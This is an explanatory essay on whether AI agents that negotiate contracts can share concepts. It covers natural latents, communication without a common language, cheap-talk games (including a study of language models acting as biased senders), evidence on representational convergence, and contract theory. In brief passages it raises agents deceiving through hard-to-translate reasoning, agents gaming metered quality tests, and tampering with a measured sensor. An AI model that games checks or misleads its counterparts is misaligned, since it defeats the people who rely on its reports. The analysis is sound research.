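The customer now points at drink 7. If "one of those" could mean any set of drinks that includes drink 7, there would be 128 candidates among the eight drinks. Since the customer and the bartender have both already sorted the drinks into groups, the only candidate is the group containing 1, 2, 5 and 7. The drawing on the menu is a second check.

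The argument works only if the drinks have this tidy structure, and real drinks usually don't. Lager and stout share something that wine lacks, but each also has features of its own. A customer who points at a stout may want a stout or any beer, and the argument doesn't determine which. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural latents can overlap or form hierarchies, but they work with the simplest case. Even unrelated drinks share some information, since they are all liquids in containers. Wentworth and Lorell deal with this by letting both inductors treat such facts as background knowledge, which no longer counts towards what the drinks share. Each inductor must then use only background knowledge that it expects the other to have. Wentworth and Lorell guess that natural latents organise most of this knowledge too, which would help the inductors agree on what belongs in it.

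They also assume that both inductors use the same Turing machine, the abstract computer on which their programs run. This matters little if a short program lets one machine imitate the other, because the length of that program can be added to the error terms. They also assume that the two observe exactly the same drinks, which they consider a much bigger simplification. A customer and a bartender, for example, see a glass from opposite sides. Two data centres with a shared archive of sensor logs come closer to meeting this assumption, and Alice could name a kind of day on the reservoir by pointing to a date in the archive.

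Finally, both inductors have to be looking for this structure. The reviewer doubted that agents with different preferences would always do so, because agents form categories partly around what matters to their decisions. For example, Alice has a reason to distinguish days when the water is too warm for her old hardware, but Bob's hardware gives him no reason to do this, even if he has the same logs.

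### Learning the concepts first and the words later

Wentworth and Lorell had earlier approached the same question using probabilities instead of shortest programs, in a project they call interoperable semantics. When two people hear "and then the fox jumped", each updates some variable in their own mental model of the story. Wentworth and Lorell ask which variables words can refer to, given that the variables must correspond across minds and that children learn words from a few examples.

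In their simplest model, words refer to clusters of similar things. Lorell tested it on a classic dataset that lists the petal and sepal length and width of about 150 irises. He ran a standard clustering program twice from different starting points, with one run standing in for Alice and the other for Bob. The observables here were the four measurements of a single flower, whereas in the bar example they were whole drinks.

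The cluster label was close to a natural latent. Leaving out any one measurement added at most 0.18 bits of uncertainty about the label (in the second run, without petal width). The labels had an entropy of 1.57 bits, about that of a choice among three equally likely options. Knowing one run's label left about 0.22 bits of uncertainty about the other's, so the best guess of one from the other would be wrong for at most 11 per cent of the flowers. Once an agent has formed the clusters, one named flower from each is enough to teach it the words.

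The theorem requires the two runs to make exactly the same predictions about new flowers. They didn't, so the 0.22 bits is a measured value, not a guaranteed bound. Both runs also started with the same four measurements. Agents that describe flowers by different features would first have to match those features. Wentworth and Lorell would ultimately base this matching on a shared sense of which things are near each other in space and time.

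Wentworth and Lorell sketch how this might work for a teacup. The cup's shape stays the same as the cup moves, so an observer can recover the shape from any one moment. The shape also explains why the arrangement of particles at one time predicts the arrangement at another. It is therefore roughly a natural latent over moments. The cup's path through space is roughly a natural latent over its particles, because they all move together. Nouns could then refer to clusters of shapes and verbs to clusters of paths, so that "a falling teacup" combines one of each. Wentworth and Lorell point out gaps in the sketch. For instance, when several objects are in view, "the shape" becomes a single variable covering all of them.

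Both models separate forming concepts from naming them, and one reader objected that forming them is the hard part. The reader argued that the brain's learning algorithm turns sensory data into useful latents before any words are involved, and that attaching words to them is then easy. They considered this first step most of the work of building human-level AI, and had misgivings about encouraging people to solve it. Wentworth replied that he also thinks concepts come first, but that language provides evidence about which concepts people have, so researchers can work backwards from it. Knowing what the concepts are doesn't provide an efficient way to learn them, and neither toy model specifies a learning method.

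The same reader doubted that anyone could characterise the latents except as whatever a human brain's learning algorithm produces. "Behind" assumes a viewer in some position, "contaminate" assumes someone with preferences, and "butterfingers" relies on an analogy. Wentworth accepted much of this for analogies and value-loaded words. He disagreed about visual words such as "edge", which researchers had also found represented in artificial neural networks, and thought "behind" was similar. He called the list some of the most useful criticism he had received in four years. The criticism should worry anyone hoping that AI agents will share the vocabulary of human agreements, since "damage" and "reasonable effort" depend on values, more like "contaminate" than "edge".

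Another reader questioned whether an agent's concepts would be suitable for sharing. A Solomonoff inductor predicts its own perceptions, so it might organise everything from its own point of view. People may describe the world in the third person largely because this makes communication possible, and an inductor working alone has no such incentive. The reader also criticised looking only for concepts that translate. If Alice finds a step in Bob's reasoning incomprehensible, she should conclude that she has failed to understand him, because she could miss a deception by ignoring that step.

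Wentworth thought the point about communication was new and interesting. He thought there was a substantial chance that AI systems would use many concepts that are hard to translate, and agreed that those concepts would then be the hardest part of the problem. But he also thought there was a substantial chance that they wouldn't, and expected that understanding human concepts first would make alien ones easier to approach. For two agents making a deal, the reader's criticism seems to matter more when one agent wants to predict the other's behaviour than when they only need to agree on a few terms.

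### Communication without shared concepts

Two parties may be able to communicate without matching concepts if each can tell whether the conversation is getting results. In *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, Juba and Sudan (2007) imagined a message from an extraterrestrial and the more ordinary case of a computer connected to a printer whose format it doesn't know. In the later theory, a user wants something from a server but doesn't know its language.

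The user tries one interpretation after another, acting on each as if it were correct and moving on if the result fails a check. In Juba and Sudan's first version, the user wants the answer to a hard computational question. It checks each answer through an interactive proof, a series of partly random questions that almost always exposes a false claim. Juba and Sudan proved that this works for any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Without a common language, the user cannot reliably get answers to problems outside this class, because it has no way to check them.

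The server has to be helpful, meaning that some user no more powerful than this one could succeed with it, whatever messages came before. Otherwise, the server might stay silent or send random replies.

*Universal Semantic Communication II* (Juba and Sudan, 2008) extends the theory to goals in general. It argues that parties without a common language can communicate if their goals are "verifiable and compatible". For example, a computer can learn to use an unknown printer if it can see what comes out, but it cannot learn to guess a coin toss that the other party keeps secret, because it gets no feedback on its guesses. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) uses the term "sensing" for the ability to detect progress. It shows that a user with suitable sensing can achieve its goal with any helpful server, and that sensing is also necessary for tasks with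 a definite end.

This method can be extremely slow. Suppose a server ignores every message that doesn't begin with its own 40-bit password. The server counts as helpful because a user that knew the password could use it. A user that doesn't know it will try, on average, half of the about 1.1 trillion possible passwords. Juba and Sudan used servers like this to prove, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, that the user's running time must grow exponentially with the length of the shortest program that can work with the server. Goldreich and colleagues present their solutions as proof that communication is possible and advise against building them.

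Juba and Sudan suggested that restricting the range of possible languages might allow faster learning. Natural latents look like a restriction of this kind. The bartender considers only the categories that the drinks naturally fall into, and one gesture is enough to identify the right one. This is an analogy between two theories, and neither theory proves it. If it holds, agents whose concepts are natural latents could avoid most of the search, while agents with arbitrary concepts would have to use trial and error.

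Success in this theory also doesn't require the parties to mean the same thing by their words. If one party used "left" for "right" and "clockwise" for "counter-clockwise", their conversation could still make sense to both. Juba and Sudan accept that such a conversation must count as a success if neither party can detect the swap. A user who wanted a valve turned clockwise and could see the valve would detect it.

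Each theory drops an assumption that the other makes. The customer in the bar doesn't need a way to test the bartender's understanding through repeated orders, but the two must share observations and background knowledge and look for the same structure. The clustering model doesn't require a common Turing machine, but the agents' features and predictions must match. Juba and Sudan's theory requires no shared concepts, but the user needs a helpful partner, a goal it can check and possibly a lot of time. The user must also be able to recover from wrong guesses. If Bob tested interpretations of "21 °C" by heating the reservoir, Alice might break off the talks long before he found the right one.

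### Knowing what a word means and telling the truth

Checking can also protect a user from lies. Juba and Sudan prove that if the range of possible servers is broad enough, a check that works for all of them must also work against malicious ones. But agents often have to rely on reports they can't check, and an agent that understands a word perfectly may still use it to mislead them.

Suppose Alice and Bob have agreed on what "the temperature at Bob's bank" means, but only Bob has sensors there. The water is equally likely to be at any temperature from 16 to 26 °C. Under their agreement, Alice decides how far Bob must cut his computing load, with deeper cuts for warmer water. She wants the cut to suit the true temperature, while Bob wants the cut that would suit water 1.2 °C cooler. Each agent's loss is the squared difference between the temperature Alice acts on and the one that agent wants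 her to act on.

Bob cannot convincingly report the exact temperature. If Alice believed his figures, he would report a temperature 1.2 °C too low. If she corrected for this by adding 1.2 °C, he would gain by reporting one 2.4 °C too low, and so on without end.

A vaguer report can be credible. Suppose Bob uses only two words, "warm" for water above 23.4 °C and "cool" for anything below. Alice's best response is to act on the middle of the range Bob reports, which is 24.7 °C for "warm" and 19.7 °C for "cool". At exactly 23.4 °C, Bob would like her to act on 22.2 °C, which is 2.5 °C from either response, so he doesn't mind which word he uses. He prefers to say "warm" when the water is warmer than that and "cool" when it is cooler. The two strategies therefore form a Nash equilibrium.

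Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that in a broad class of such cases, the better-informed party in equilibrium reveals only which interval the truth lies in. Economists call such messages cheap talk, because sending them does not directly reduce the sender's payoff and the receiver cannot verify them. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, corrected mistakes in the original proof, and the theorem stands.

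The further apart the parties' interests are, the fewer useful words they can have. Let b be the distance between what the two want, as a fraction of the whole range. For Alice and Bob, b is 0.12. With N intervals, each must be 4b longer than the one before, and they fit into the range only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. A b of 0.12 allows up to two intervals, 0.04 allows four and 0.01 allows seven. Once b reaches 0.25, only one interval fits and Alice learns nothing from Bob's words.

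This loss of precision leaves both agents worse off. Alice's typical error (the root mean square) is about 1.9 °C, compared with 2.9 °C if Bob said nothing and zero if she knew the temperature. Bob's average loss is about 5.0, compared with 1.4 if Alice knew the exact temperature. He would therefore do better if he could make himself report honestly and convince her that he had.

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) had eight language models play the sender in a version of this game, with a preference for actions that were too high. The models typically reported the true value plus their bias rather than sending vague messages, so anyone who knew the bias could subtract it and recover the truth. At a bias of 0.12, their messages conveyed about 82 per cent of the possible information, compared with 18 per cent in the two-word equilibrium. The 82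 per cent figure excludes one model that often ignored the required message format.

Some of the models were capable of vaguer messages. When told how many intervals the equilibrium had, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84 to 99 per cent of its messages, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 65 to 80 per cent. But in this experiment a model lost less by revealing everything than by naming intervals, because the receiver was a statistical procedure that Hasani Balyani and colleagues fitted to each model's own messages, so it corrected for any constant exaggeration. The experiment therefore doesn't test what the models would do if vagueness benefited them.

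## Do trained AI systems in fact arrive at shared concepts?

The theorems guarantee translation only between agents that meet certain conditions, and they don't establish whether trained networks meet those conditions. Wentworth and Lorell still expect concepts to converge in most cases. Their reasons include how quickly babies learn words and a 2024 study that compared the internals of many neural networks. Newer work has narrowed the conclusions that study can support.

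### The Platonic representation hypothesis

A neural network turns each input into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that its later stages use. This vector is the network's representation of the input and can be pictured as a point in space. Researchers can't usefully compare the numbers from two networks directly, because training gives each network different axes. But they can check whether inputs that are close together in one network are also close together in the other.

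Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks are converging on one statistical model of reality, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. The name alludes to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of real things.

Their main measure counts shared neighbours. For each item in a collection, it finds the ten nearest items in each network's space. If three items appear in both lists, the score for that item is 0.3, and the overall score is the average across all items. Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models and found that models that did well on a range of tasks were more alike than models that did badly. They then gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the matching captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision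 models.

The highest score for a language model and a vision model was only 0.16, which means they shared 1.6 of ten neighbours on average. With 1,024 pictures, chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 indicates poor agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

Huh and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason to expect convergence. Some networks are trained to judge whether two observations occurred close together in time. In an idealised world, the similarity such a network assigns to events a and b approaches log [P(a|b)/P(a)] plus a constant, where P(a|b) is the probability of finding a near b. If pictures and sentences are both one-to-one records of the same events, these probabilities are the same for both, so the two networks learn the same similarities. Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and they accept that the proof doesn't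 cover this case.

Shared neighbours are evidence that two networks would group the same examples together, which is what the customer and the bartender needed. But even a perfect score would not show that the networks' concepts are natural latents. Two copies of one network share every neighbour, and they also share any feature that records the random noise in a single sensor reading. That feature isn't redundant, so a third network that predicts equally well might contain nothing like it. Translation can also be possible when the score is low. Suppose Alice's network arranges four temperatures in the order 17, 18, 23, 24 and Bob's arranges them as 17, 23, 18, 24. No temperature has the same nearest neighbour in both, but a four-entry dictionary translates between them perfectly.

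### How much of the agreement is real

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways bigger networks can look more alike without being so. Measures that compare the overall shape of two spaces give unrelated networks a positive score that grows with the number of entries in their vectors. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances of a lucky match.

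To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. They applied this to 204 pairs of language and vision models. With centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure of overall shape, the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. With a measure of shared neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. The networks matched in which items were close together but not in how close they were.

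In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argued that even the shared neighbours reflect only broad categories. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may have little to do with it, because the collection contains nothing closer. With millions of pictures, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same model of car. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million, the score for one language model and one vision model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Scores for pairs of vision models and pairs of language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. Agreement between language and vision models was stable only when the number of neighbours compared grew with the collection, at 1 per cent of its size.

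Longer captions closed some of the gap, but the improvement stopped at 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent models with higher scores on reasoning tests no longer matched vision models more closely.

Part of the dispute is about what should count as convergence. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the measures test different criteria, so a pair of networks can meet one and fail another. In their account, the training procedure and objective determine which criteria separately trained networks reliably meet. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that a similarity score depends on the data used for the comparison, and that researchers haven't agreed on what the networks are supposed to be converging to.

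For two agents built on language models, the results are fairly encouraging. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models descriptions of pictures and found that the distances between items within a category had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 across the models. Agents that learned from different kinds of data may share much less. If Alice learned about reservoirs from text and Bob from sensor readings, both might separate warm water from cool without both having a concept of the reservoir's average temperature.

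### Translating vectors without a dictionary

A working translation is better evidence of translatability than a similarity score. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang et al., 2025) introduces vec2vec, a system that translates between embedding models, which turn a passage of text into a single vector. Its training data never includes the same passage encoded by both models.

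vec2vec maps both models' vectors into a common space and out again. During training, a second network tries to tell translated vectors from genuine ones, and the translator learns to fool it. That alone could produce plausible vectors with the wrong meanings. So the training also requires that a vector translated there and back returns close to where it started, and that passages keep their distances from one another.

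To test the system, Jha and colleagues translated a passage's vector from one model to another and looked for the closest match among 8,192 of the second model's own vectors. Three of the five models already placed passages so similarly that matching them needed almost no translation. For the other pairs of models, the correct passage came first in 82 to 100 per cent of cases with translation and almost never without it.

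The translator was trained on questions and Wikipedia passages, and it did much worse on medical records. For translation from the model GTR to the model E5, the success rate fell from 84 per cent to 1 per cent. Yet the average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, hardly changed (0.83 and 0.82). Medical records probably resemble one another more than passages on assorted topics do, so a translation can be close to the right vector and still not identify the right record. Contract terms may pose a similar problem when their meanings are close, as with "surface temperature" and "average temperature".

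Unlike the theorem, vec2vec produces a translation, though an approximate one. But it translates whole vectors and doesn't identify which parts are redundant across observations. Jha and colleagues usually trained it on a million vectors from each model and picked the best of several training runs because the method is unstable. An agent might also refuse to supply its vectors, since Jha and colleagues showed that translated vectors can reveal the contents of private emails.

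### Shared data and shared designs

Most of these models learned from overlapping parts of the internet, and many use the same basic design, the transformer. Their agreement may come from this shared data and design, in which case it is weak evidence about agents that have neither. Huh and colleagues raised a related concern, that developers often aim for human-like systems and favour designs that suit the available hardware.

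Some evidence suggests that the similarity between models comes from their design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models had a CKA similarity of 0.864 before training, when their settings were random, and 0.612 after training. Part of the higher figure could come from the inflation that Gröger and colleagues found in this measure. Even so, a raw score of 0.6 can't show that the models learned the same concepts, because models that had learned nothing scored higher.

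Other evidence points to the text. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), words on related topics formed clear clusters in three of four language models, but synonyms with dissimilar spellings did so in only one. This pattern is better explained by the models learning which words tend to occur together than by a common grasp of meaning, though the paper leaves the question open.

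Models that never learned from human text are therefore a useful comparison. Kakar's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* describes a 2026 study by Zhenzhu Li and Aron Walsh of seven models that predict how atoms behave in materials. Li and Walsh described each arrangement of atoms by its relation to a fixed set of reference arrangements, called anchors. This makes the models' representations comparable, just as a town's distances from several cities locate it on a map whichever way up the map is. The seven models differed in design and training data but organised atoms in very similar ways, including the trends of the periodic table. Li and Walsh could also join parts of one model's representation to parts of another's.

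This result weakens the explanation that models converge because they learn from human text, but these models had a common task and were trained on the same physics. There is less reason to expect agents that do different jobs to converge. The method also needs anchors that every model can process. Alice and Bob could use dates in their shared sensor archive, but two agents without common observations would have no anchors.

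### Agents that exchange internal states

Some agents communicate by passing internal states instead of words. As a language model reads, each layer stores two vectors for every word or part of a word, and the model uses this store, called the KV cache, as it writes. *KVMARK* (2026) describes a system, LatentMAS, in which one agent hands its full cache to another, which continues as if it had done the reading itself. The agents must have the same architecture. A similar method in *Agent Primitives* (2026) also requires the same parameters, which makes the agents copies of one model. Copies have the same concepts from the start, so their success is not evidence about whether separately trained models converge.

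Different models usually need a trained converter. In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) built one that sends a compressed summary of what the receiver doesn't already know. In early experiments with agents that had read different material, exact-match accuracy rose by 23 per cent, and the exchange was 8.5 times as fast as text. *Swarm Telepathy* (2026) presents a converter between families of models.

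Good results on a task don't prove that the agents communicated, because the receiver may have solved the problem on its own. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) cites an audit by Zhang and Emu, who found that agents can seem to exchange information while the channel carries little. A simple check would be to replace the message with one from an unrelated problem and see whether the receiver does worse, as it should if it relied on the original message. The same paper cites a controlled study by Wenzel in which sending internal states worked as well as sending text, but never better.

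A successful converter shows that the sender's state contains something the receiver can use. This is a modest result by the theorem's standard, because even a raw log of sensor readings contains Alice's concept of temperature. Building a converter also requires running both models and training on their internals, which is easier to arrange within one company than between two agents whose owners are negotiating with each other.

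### When training must recover the true latents

Unlike measurements, identifiability results prove that a training method recovers the latents that generated the data, provided the world and the method satisfy stated assumptions. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, May 2026) proves such a result for LeJEPA, which trains a network on pairs of related views, such as two nearby frames of a video.

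LeJEPA trains the network to make the vectors for the two views as close as possible, and to make the vectors for all inputs together follow a standard Gaussian distribution, a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. Without the second requirement, the network could satisfy the first by giving every input the same vector.

Klindt and colleagues assume a world with n independent latents, each following a standard Gaussian distribution. If z is the list of latents behind one view, the list behind the other is

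z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the views. The network sees only observations that some unknown function has produced from z.

1. Once the vectors have the required spread, bringing the two views' vectors closer is the same as making them more strongly correlated.
2. Any feature the network learns is a sum of a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. Between the two views, the linear part has correlation ρ, the quadratic part ρ² and the cubic part ρ³. If ρ is 0.9, these are 0.9, 0.81 and about 0.73.
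3. Any curved part therefore lowers the correlation, so the best features are purely linear. The Gaussian demand then leaves only rotations and reflections of z.

If Alice's and Bob's networks both reach this optimum for the same z, each holds a rotated or reflected copy of z, so a single rotation or reflection converts one copy into the other. Alice and Bob could find this conversion from n sufficiently varied observations that both have seen. Their sensors could differ, as long as each agent's sensors determine z completely. But neither agent necessarily has a separate number for temperature. If the latents are temperature and flow rate, one of Bob's numbers might be their sum and another their difference.

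Under these assumptions, z mediates between the two views but isn't a natural latent over them, because the second view doesn't determine it. Even with ρ at 0.99, estimating each latent from the second view alone leaves an error with a standard deviation of at least about 0.14, compared with 1 for the latent itself. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem therefore gives Alice no guarantee about z, because their Bob may use any latent that mediates. Klindt and colleagues can guarantee more because they also fix how Bob learns.

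Natural latents, however, don't have to be Gaussian or independent of one another. In the thermometer example, "cool or warm" was an exact natural latent, but the LeJEPA theorem doesn't cover it because it has only two values. Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse, that among worlds with independent latents, unchanging statistics and additive noise, only Gaussian ones ensure that the best features are linear.

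In simulations that met the assumptions, the method recovered up to 1,024 latents almost perfectly. Klindt and colleagues then tested it on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from a Gaussian distribution, a linear fit explained up to 95 per cent of the variance. When the arm was carrying out a task instead, the true angles explained at most half of the variance in the learned vectors. The vectors predicted the angles better, explaining at best about 80 per cent of the variance in each angle. The task data broke several assumptions at once, so the experiment doesn't show which one mattered most. The weaker results are still a concern for agents like Alice and Bob, which learn from machines that are being run for a purpose.

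### Measuring mediation and redundancy in a network

No published study appears to have tested both natural latent conditions inside trained neural networks. Lorell's iris experiment came closest, but it measured redundancy for the labels of a clustering program. Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months around the start of 2024 trying to edit natural latents inside an image generator, but it didn't work very well. They chose the quickest approach at every step, so the failure is only weak evidence against the theory.

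A test on the reservoir could start with a candidate latent from Bob's network and sensor readings from the two banks, X₁ and X₂. To measure redundancy, an engineer would train one program to predict the latent from X₁ alone and another to predict it from X₂ alone. A program's average error in bits cannot be lower than the true uncertainty about the latent given its readings, so low errors from both programs on enough fresh data would be good evidence of redundancy.

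Mediation is harder to establish. The engineer would train one program to predict X₂ from the latent alone and another to predict it from the latent and X₁. If the second program did no better, that could mean X₁ adds nothing beyond the latent, or that the program failed to find a subtle pattern in X₁. A missed pattern would make the latent look like a better mediator than it is.

Even a latent that passed both tests would not be covered by the theorem's guarantee, because separately trained networks never make exactly the same predictions, and small differences can matter a great deal. *minimal motivation of natural latents* points out that agents could in principle settle these differences by experiment, since they disagree about what will happen. That could take a long time for rare events. In the earlier example of the copied file, even if Bob was right, the agents would have to check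 about 1,000 pairs of files on average to find a copy.

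## What can a contract written in shared concepts do?

Suppose Alice and Bob agree on what "the temperature of the reservoir" refers to, and they sign a contract to keep it at or below 21 °C. An enforcer, such as a court, an arbitrator or the platform both agents run on, then has to check the temperature and penalise whoever overheats the water.

### Terms that agents can describe, observe and verify

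Economists who study contracts distinguish three properties of a term. A term is describable if the parties can write it down when they sign, observable if both will later know the facts it depends on, and verifiable if the enforcer can also establish those facts. The table applies these tests to four things that Alice and Bob might want in a contract.

| Possible term | Describable in advance? | Observable by both? | Verifiable? |
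|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature of well-mixed water | Yes | Yes | Yes, with any thermometer |
| How hard Bob tries to limit his heat | Yes | No, only Bob knows | No |
| What a new cooling device is worth to Alice | Yes, as a sum of money | Perhaps | No |
| The design of a device not yet invented | No | Yes, once it exists | Yes, once it exists |

A contract is incomplete if it doesn't account for everything the parties want it to. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, lists three common explanations: the enforcer can't verify some facts, the parties can't foresee or describe them, or writing them all down costs too much. Incompleteness is normal. Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, points to the US State Department's mandate, which is to promote the country's "long-range security and well-being" but doesn't mention the many events that should affect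 how the department does so.

Shared concepts help most directly with describing a contract's terms, since two agents can't write down a term that only one of them can express. But an influential argument in economics implies that description is often the least important of these problems.

### Contracts about things nobody can describe yet

In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Maskin and Tirole (1999) argue that parties who can't describe future events can write a contract about payoffs instead and fill in the physical details later. They prove that, under certain conditions, such parties do as well as if they could have described everything. The parties must be able to put probabilities on their possible payoffs, and they must both learn the facts afterwards. They must also either commit not to renegotiate or be averse to risk.

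The difficulty is getting the parties to report payoffs honestly. Suppose Alice wants Bob's engineers to invent a device that cools the water his centre returns. Nobody can describe the device yet. Once it exists, both agents will know what it is worth to Alice, but a court will know only whether Bob has delivered it. Maskin gives a mechanism for a case where both parties invest. A simplified version, where only Bob invests, works as follows.

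1. Alice announces what the device is worth to her and pays Bob that amount minus 4. Each extra unit of value then earns Bob one more unit, so he has the right incentive to spend on research.
2. If the device is worth 10 and Alice is honest, she pays 6 and gains 4. If she says it is worth 6, she pays only 2 and gains 8.
3. Bob may challenge her announcement. Alice then pays him a fine of 5, and he offers her a choice between buying the device for 8 and having no deal.
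4. Someone who valued the device at 6 would refuse to pay 8. Alice values it at 10, so she accepts, which exposes her lie. After the fine she has lost 3.
5. If Alice refuses the offer, the challenge fails and Bob pays a fine of 10. He therefore has no reason to challenge an honest announcement.

The weak point is Bob's fine, which has to go to an outsider. If it went to Alice, she would refuse the offer even after lying, because she would gain 10. But just before Bob pays the outsider, both agents would do better to cancel the fine and split the 10 between them. Alice would then break even by refusing but lose 3 by accepting, so she would refuse and Bob's justified challenge would fail.

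Maskin's remedy is to replace the fine with a gamble in which Bob is equally likely to pay Alice a large sum or receive the same sum from her. Alice gains nothing on average, but Bob will want to avoid the gamble if he dislikes risk. Whether this works for AI agents depends on how their developers built them, because an agent that simply maximises its expected profit is indifferent to a fair gamble, however large.

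Hart and Moore (1999), in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*, replied to Maskin and Tirole with a model meant to give incomplete contracts a rigorous basis. As Maskin describes it, there are so many possible states, and renegotiation is so hard to prevent, that the parties do no better with such a mechanism than with no contract at all. He objects that this result holds only if the parties are risk-neutral.

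Tirole gives a simpler example of how renegotiation can undermine a contract. A research contract sets a price of 7 for a useful device worth 10. Alice can pretend the device is useless, reject it, and negotiate a new price. If the agents split the gains equally, she pays 5. Tirole shows that more elaborate contracts can't give the inventor more than half the value either, if the parties can renegotiate and the inventor could not describe the invention in advance.

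Small misunderstandings could also undermine the mechanism. It assumes that the value of the device is common knowledge, meaning that both agents know it, know that the other knows it, and so on. *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) proved that arbitrarily small departures from common knowledge stop the mechanism that Maskin's is based on from producing even approximately truthful reports. Agents whose concepts match only approximately would probably depart further from common knowledge.

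So a contract about payoffs needs less shared vocabulary for physical events, but each agent must know very precisely what the other values, and that may itself require translation. A contract about something an outsider can measure avoids this problem.

### Why a redundant term is easier to check

Redundancy, one of the two conditions for a natural latent, should make a contract term easier to check as well as to translate, though neither Wentworth and Lorell nor Maskin and Tirole draw this conclusion. In a well-mixed reservoir, Alice can check the water temperature from her own bank without relying on Bob's reports. An enforcer that trusts neither agent can measure it anywhere in the reservoir, so an agent that wanted to fake the result would have to fake it everywhere.

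She would then have no need for the vague reports that Bob gave in the earlier example of cheap talk.

However, redundancy doesn't guarantee that every clause is easy to check. Suppose a thermometer is accurate to within 0.1 °C and the water is equally likely to be at any temperature from 16 to 26 °C. A reading leaves doubt about whether the water is above 21 °C only when it falls within 0.1 °C of that limit, which happens about 2 per cent of the time. The average remaining uncertainty about the clause is therefore at most 0.02 bits. But cooling costs Bob money, so once he has signed, he will keep the water as close to 21 °C as he can. Readings will then often fall in the doubtful range, and the remaining uncertainty could approach a full bit.

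A charge that rises gradually with the temperature would handle this better than a single limit, because a measurement error of 0.1 °C would then change the bill only slightly. A more general problem is that redundancy depends on the usual patterns in the data, and a contract gives the parties reasons to act in ways that change those patterns.

### Cooling only the sensor

Suppose the contract names one sensor, and Bob runs a pipe of cold water to it. The sensor now reads 20 °C while the rest of the reservoir is at 25 °C. Before the contract, the sensor's reading was enough to determine the temperature of the whole reservoir. Now it provides almost no information about the rest, so the reservoir's temperature is no longer redundant. The agents still agree on what "temperature" means, and Bob may even use his understanding of the term to decide which water to cool. This is an example of Goodhart's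 law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it.

Alice can make this cheating harder by having the enforcer measure at random places. If Bob cools only a fifth of the water, the chance that three random measurements all fall in the cooled part is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. To pass reliably, he would have to cool most of the reservoir, which is what Alice wanted. Redundancy keeps the number of measurements small, since one is normally enough and the others only deter tampering. In August, however, the temperature varies with depth even if Bob hasn't tampered with the water, so a difference between measurements doesn't prove that he cheated.

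Before signing, then, Alice should ask whether a term would still be redundant if Bob tried to influence the measurement. The earlier result about mixtures of distributions suggests that she could look for a term that stays approximately natural whether Bob is honest or cheats in any of the ways she can think of.

Contracts between programs often use terms that are easy to verify because a platform can log them. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, propose contracts that limit how much text an agent may process, how many outside services it may call and how long it may run. They cite a research system in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. A spending limit would have stopped them, but an agent can stay within its budget by doing poor work. Ye and Tan therefore add quality tests, but a party paid for passing a test has a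 reason to aim at passing it rather than at doing good work.

### Effort, costs and intentions

Some terms are hard to check even if nobody tampers with the evidence. Suppose Bob's engineers have an 80 per cent chance of inventing the device if they work hard and a 40 per cent chance if they don't, and Alice initially considers hard work and slack work equally likely. If they succeed, she should consider hard work twice as likely as slack work. If they fail, she should consider slack work three times as likely as hard work. On average, 0.88 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about their effort remains after she sees the result, so effort is far from redundant. Alice and Bob may therefore understand "hard work" in exactly the same way and still be unable to enforce a contract that requires it.

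The usual solution is to pay for results, but this can reduce the total gain. In Tirole's model, a research unit chooses its effort, which sets its chance of success, and has no money to pay a fine if it fails. Suppose the device is worth 10 to Alice and a success probability of e costs Bob 5e². The total gain, 10e − 5e², reaches its maximum of 5 at e = 1. If Alice offers a reward y for success, Bob chooses e = y/10, and she expects to gain (y/10)(10 − y). She does best with a reward of 5, which leads Bob to choose a success probability of one half. The total gain is then 3.75, a quarter less than the maximum, even though both agents understand the contract and the enforcer can verify success.

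Private costs raise a similar problem. Only Bob knows how much paid work he loses by cooling the water, so a clause that compensates him for his losses gives him a reason to exaggerate them. Maskin's challenge mechanism doesn't help, because it requires Alice to know when he is lying. Intentions are an even harder problem. If the reservoir reaches 23 °C, the temperature alone can't show whether Bob overheated it deliberately or made a bad forecast.

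### Contracts that software enforces

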